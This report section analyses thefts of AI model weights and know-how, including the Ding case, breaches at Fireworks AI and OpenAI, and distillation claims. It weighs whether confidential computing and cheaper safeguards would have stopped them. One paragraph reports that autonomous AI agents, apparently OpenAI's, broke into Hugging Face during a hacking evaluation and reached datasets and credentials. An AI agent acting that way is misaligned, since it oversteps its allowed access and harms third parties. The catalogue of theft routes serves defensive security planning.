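The theft most closely connected with custom chips involved documents about the chips. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded them to his own computer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, which does not list model weights among the stolen material, the files described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom networking card.

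Ding was also looking for business in China. A young company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He ruled that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

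The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined, but reports disagree on the amount. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

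None of the TPU's protections could have stopped him, because he took documents that his job allowed him to open. A company that designs its own chips also has new secrets to protect, and it has to keep them on ordinary computers where engineers can work on them.

### Break-ins

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*.

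The closest thing to a publicly confirmed theft of model weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to be two break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026, criminals used stolen internal credentials to reach passwords and keys that a few customers had stored for test jobs. The second began on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, the intruders used that company's systems to reach those machines and run their own program (Greig, 2026, in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

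*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruders reached billing records, parts of some datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. UNN's summary of a Bloomberg report, *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, reports tens of thousands of files and describes the models as "partially created", but links these to the first break-in. Both accounts describe something far less serious than the theft of a leading developer's newest model. Neither names the models or says whether anyone could run them.

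Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its service for running models, which by default keeps no record of them. But Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that the intruders exposed some chats from the workplace software company Notion. Both can be true, since Notion also used Fireworks to sort its customers' AI conversations into categories, and the chats may have been in the datasets for that work. If so, a TEE around the live service would not have protected them, because Notion had already sent copies to another part of Fireworks.

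Fireworks links its break-ins to a wider wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to a model and resell it. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen victims run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. These thieves don't need the weights, because a stolen password lets them use the model at the victim's expense.

Three other incidents involved data or customers' models:

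- **Hugging Face.** In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into this company, which hosts AI models and datasets. It reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials that the company's services use, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later found that its own agents, which were taking part in a hacking evaluation, had probably carried out the attack.
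- **Mercor.** This company recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach in spring 2026, after attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a piece of software that it used. Reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed (Fortune, 2026).
- **Vertex AI.** In November 2024 the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed two flaws in Google's platform for building and running custom models. An attacker who got a victim to deploy one poisoned model could have copied the victim's other tuned models as well. Google fixed the flaws, and Dark Reading's *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs* mentions no actual theft.

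### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large distillation campaigns. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling its models. These claims come from the accusers, and distillation is hard to prove from outside because outsiders can't see the copied answers once they have been used to train another model.

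Keeping the weights secret does nothing to prevent someone from making a copy that resembles the original model in some tasks.

### Would the hardware have stopped them?

The table assumes that the victim had both accelerators with encrypted memory and a key service that checks attestations. The verdicts are judgements based on the public facts, not investigators' findings. The last column names an ordinary measure that might have helped.

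| Case | What the attacker got | Would the hardware have stopped it? (this report's judgement) | Ordinary alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | **No.** Researchers needed weights they could read | Fewer recipients |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | **Yes, probably.** The customer could have run the model without being able to copy it | Access over the internet only |
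| Ding, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and systems | **No.** He was allowed to open them | Alerts on uploads to personal accounts |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions | **No.** They were in a messaging system | Fewer people in each discussion |
| Vertex AI flaws, 2024 | Nothing known; customers' models at risk | **Partly.** A separate key for each model could have kept the others locked | Narrower permissions |
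| Mercor, 2026 | Company and user data, possibly customers' datasets | **No.** The malicious code was in software that the company itself ran | Checks on software updates |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal datasets, credentials | **Partly.** Encrypted datasets could have stayed locked, unless the intruder controlled an approved program | Narrower permissions |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Customers' passwords and keys | **Partly.** A stolen staff credential alone would not have been enough | Short-lived credentials |
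| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Parts of datasets, unfinished weights | **Partly.** The intruders' own program would have failed attestation | Separate networks; limits on outgoing data |
| Distillation, reported 2026 | Millions of answers | **No.** The service sent out the answers as normal | Identity checks and limits on accounts |

Wherever the answer is "yes" or "partly", the key service provides most of the protection. As far as the public accounts show, none of these attackers tried to read an accelerator's memory, so encrypting it would have made little difference by itself. A developer can run a key service with Nvidia's accelerators, so it does not need its own chip for this.

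The hardware seems most likely to have helped in the second Fireworks break-in, but using it there would have been awkward because researchers write and run new programs all day on development machines. If the key service had to approve each program first, the researchers would either work more slowly or give themselves a general exemption, which an intruder could also use.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only incidents that became public. Ding's theft was revealed by a prosecution, Fireworks had to warn its customers, and whoever leaked LLaMA wanted people to download it. A state intelligence service would want to keep its theft secret from the victim. If it bribed a cloud administrator to copy weights from a host's memory, the developer might not notice, or might notice and keep quiet, as OpenAI did for over a year about a much smaller incident. The AI experts consulted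 for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) consistently reported that foreign states were actively targeting American AI, but they published no list of cases.

Confidential computing makes it harder to steal models and data by reading a host's memory, tapping a cable or recruiting a cloud administrator. A count of known thefts probably misses some that used these methods and so understates the technology's value, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much. Even a state has no reason to tap a cable if it can get the same material with a stolen password.

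### RAND's catalogue of attack routes

One way to avoid this bias is to count the routes a thief could take, including those no one has been caught using. RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 routes in nine categories. The table shows which of them an accelerator's security could affect. The examples are based on RAND's, and the assessments are again this report's own.

| RAND's category | Example | Effect of accelerator security |
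|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw that nobody has fixed | Strong if the flaw is on the host, none if it is in the approved program |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee out of a password | Strong for a host administrator's password, none for one that can change the release conditions |
| Undermining the access control system | A hidden backdoor in a security product | None; the accelerator's own security becomes another target |
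| Bypassing the security system | Finding a less protected copy of the weights | None |
| AI-specific attacks | Distillation | Little |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Tapping a cable, recording a chip's emissions | Strong against taps, little against emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | Carrying off a machine | Strong against simple theft, weaker against a skilled attacker with a probe |
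| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with software or equipment before delivery | Some, if start-up checks catch the change |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job applicants | Strong for staff who only run the hosts, none for those who approve programs |

The hardware strongly affects some routes in five categories but doesn't close any category completely. The table doesn't measure how much of the danger is in each row. A forgotten backup on an unprotected server counts as only one of the 38 routes, but a thief who finds it doesn't need another route.

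Ding and the intruder at OpenAI took know-how, not weights. RAND's newer report, on algorithmic insights, identifies 44 attack routes for stealing such know-how. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are so widely spread. It also finds that the measures for its lower levels of protection closely match good industry practice, so many leading developers may already have them. These measures mostly concern people and office computers, where accelerator security can't help.

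### What 14 experts thought it was worth

Gekker and colleagues asked 14 specialists at a workshop to rate the importance of a long list of projects the field could work on. Seven of the specialists came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Confidential computing for weights, code and other key parts of AI systems came fourth. It ranked below a national policy to deter theft by other states, better sharing of information about threats and attacks, and rules for what AI agents may do. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using weights came eighth.

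The ranking is less solid than it looks. Participants gave each project between one and five points, which Gekker and colleagues converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before taking the average. Confidential computing scored 42.73, a number that fits if eleven people rated it, four of them giving it a five and the other seven a four:

(4 × 100 + 7 × 10) ÷ 11 ≈ 42.73

If one of those four had given confidential computing a four instead, its average would have dropped to about 34.5 and it would have come ninth. But the ratings show broad agreement that it matters, since opinions varied about as little as for any of the 68 projects.

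Gekker and colleagues also estimated cost-effectiveness. They divided each project's importance score by the effort it would take, as judged by seven more experts, and by one plus the number of existing projects with the same aim. Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects in their detailed table. Government background checks for staff in sensitive jobs scored 0.48, but the workshop had given them a much lower importance score than confidential computing, at 24.20. An online library of security guidance scored highest, at 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75.

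Confidential computing scores low in this column because the experts think it is hard to build and because many groups are already building it, so one more project would add little. The low score doesn't mean that it protects badly. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential computing in Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing so in Amazon's.

Three of the RAND paper's authors work for Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when it and Anthropic wrote the design paper on confidential inference. Irregular sells security assessments to AI developers, a conflict of interest that the RAND paper discloses. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this conflict had influenced the recommendations. The scores are opinions about where to spend effort and don't measure how many thefts were prevented.

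### A rough estimate

Suppose that 20% of the risk of theft comes through routes that the hardware covers, and that it blocks 80% of the thefts on those routes. Total risk then falls by

0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16%.

But some thieves will try another way. If half of those whom the hardware stops succeed by a different route, the reduction is only

0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.08, or 8%.

All three inputs are assumptions, and changing them within reason changes the answer enormously:

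| | Risk on covered routes | Share blocked | Blocked thieves who succeed elsewhere | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5% | 50% | 75% | 0.6% |
| Example above | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Optimistic | 60% | 90% | 10% | 49% |

The **risk on covered routes** is unknown because of the secrecy described above, and it also depends on the thief. The risk would be low from a criminal gang that relies on stolen passwords, but might be high from an intelligence service with people inside a cloud company. A developer that rents all its machines from other companies faces a larger share of its risk on these routes than one that keeps machines in its own buildings.

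The share of thefts that hardware blocks depends on the product and on whether the developer uses it correctly. Meta's auditors found a service that didn't check whether its GPUs had their protections switched on. Gekker and colleagues call the gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and systems in real use "substantial", so there is little experience to draw on.

The share of blocked thieves who succeed elsewhere depends on the rest of the developer's security. If a research server holds an unprotected copy of the same weights, nearly all of them can steal that copy instead, and even the most secure accelerator prevents almost no theft.

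This last input makes the hardware more useful to a developer that already has good security. Suppose the total risk is 100 units, 20 of them on the covered routes, and better passwords, vetting and storage halve the other 80, leaving a total of 60. If nobody switches to another route, the hardware still removes 16 units, but that is 27% of the new total, up from 16% of the old one. Fewer thieves would also find another way in. A developer with weak passwords should probably fix those before it pays for confidential accelerators.

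The calculation also treats every theft as equally bad. If the theft of one leading model by a hostile state would do more harm than a hundred leaks of old models, a measure that stops only a few thefts could still be worth its price.

### Cheaper safeguards

Thiergart and colleagues combine accelerator security with several measures that need no new chip. Three of them are easy to compare with it.

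**Fewer people.** Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal them, independently of the others. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With 50 people it is about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the risk grows as more people get access. The main drawback of a shorter access list is inconvenience, since researchers have to ask someone else to run certain jobs for them.

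If two people must approve every copy of the weights, a thief needs an accomplice. Among the same 50 people, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.1%. That figure assumes people act independently, but real colleagues are less independent because whoever bribes one can try to bribe another. The second person also has to take the job seriously. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models and two-person working in the most secure areas, after five grades of staff vetting. Even then, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

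**Limits on outgoing data** can slow theft. Copying out a terabyte of weights takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The SL5 draft calls for a physical limit of this kind on the areas that hold the weights, so that it still works if an intruder has beaten every other defence. It also works against an intruder inside the approved program, whom confidential computing can't stop.

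The limit need not slow the service for customers, because text takes little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries roughly 310,000 tokens every second, enough for about 6,000 people who each receive 50 tokens per second. A large service would need many such connections, and the developer would have to count and monitor them all because weights could leave through any of them. A thief could also round the weights first, as someone had done with Mistral's model. At half a byte per weight, the transfer would take less than five days instead of nine. The limit therefore delays a theft, which helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic.

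Limiting data transfers is less suitable for training. Thiergart and colleagues keep each protected area inside one building, and data that exceeds the limit has to move between buildings on encrypted drives. They admit that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A developer that trains that way might find confidential computing cheaper.

The bandwidth limit also doesn't protect small amounts of data. Ding's 2,000 pages would be around six megabytes as plain text, which would take about five seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. The limit wouldn't stop distillation either. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 64 gigabytes, which would take about 14 hours to send over the same connection. To guard against distillation, a developer has to look at who its customers are and what they ask for.

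These measures all cost money, but a developer can introduce most of them within months, on whatever chips it has. Confidential computing costs more, because even a small slowdown wastes expensive hardware. Unlike a shorter access list, though, it protects against people the developer can't vet, such as a cloud company's administrators.

### Could anyone measure the effect?

Both RAND and Gekker and colleagues rely on expert judgement. Neither compares thefts before and after a developer adopted protected hardware, which would be extremely difficult, mainly because there are few developers and, as far as anyone knows, few thefts.

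Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year of having its model weights stolen, and the hardware reduces this by 16%, to 4.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need nearly 11,000 years of experience from developers with the hardware and as many from developers without it. With ten developers in each group, the study would take more than a thousand years.

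The data could also mislead. A developer that buys confidential accelerators has probably also hired more security staff, who could be the reason for a fall in thefts. Better monitoring would uncover thefts that the developer used to miss, so the recorded number could rise while the actual number fell. The study would need confidential reports of both failed and successful attempts, the date each protection came into use, and the route each thief took.

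A controlled test would be far quicker. A developer could put dummy weights on two sets of machines that differ only in their protection, and hire a skilled team to steal them. If the team succeeded in half of its attempts on the ordinary machines and a tenth of those on the protected ones, roughly 20 attempts on each would be enough to show the difference. Limiting the team to the routes that the hardware covers would measure the share of attempts it blocks. Letting the team choose any route would show how often it bypasses the protection. The test would not show how much of the real risk lies on each route, because hired testers can't reveal what foreign intelligence services are doing.
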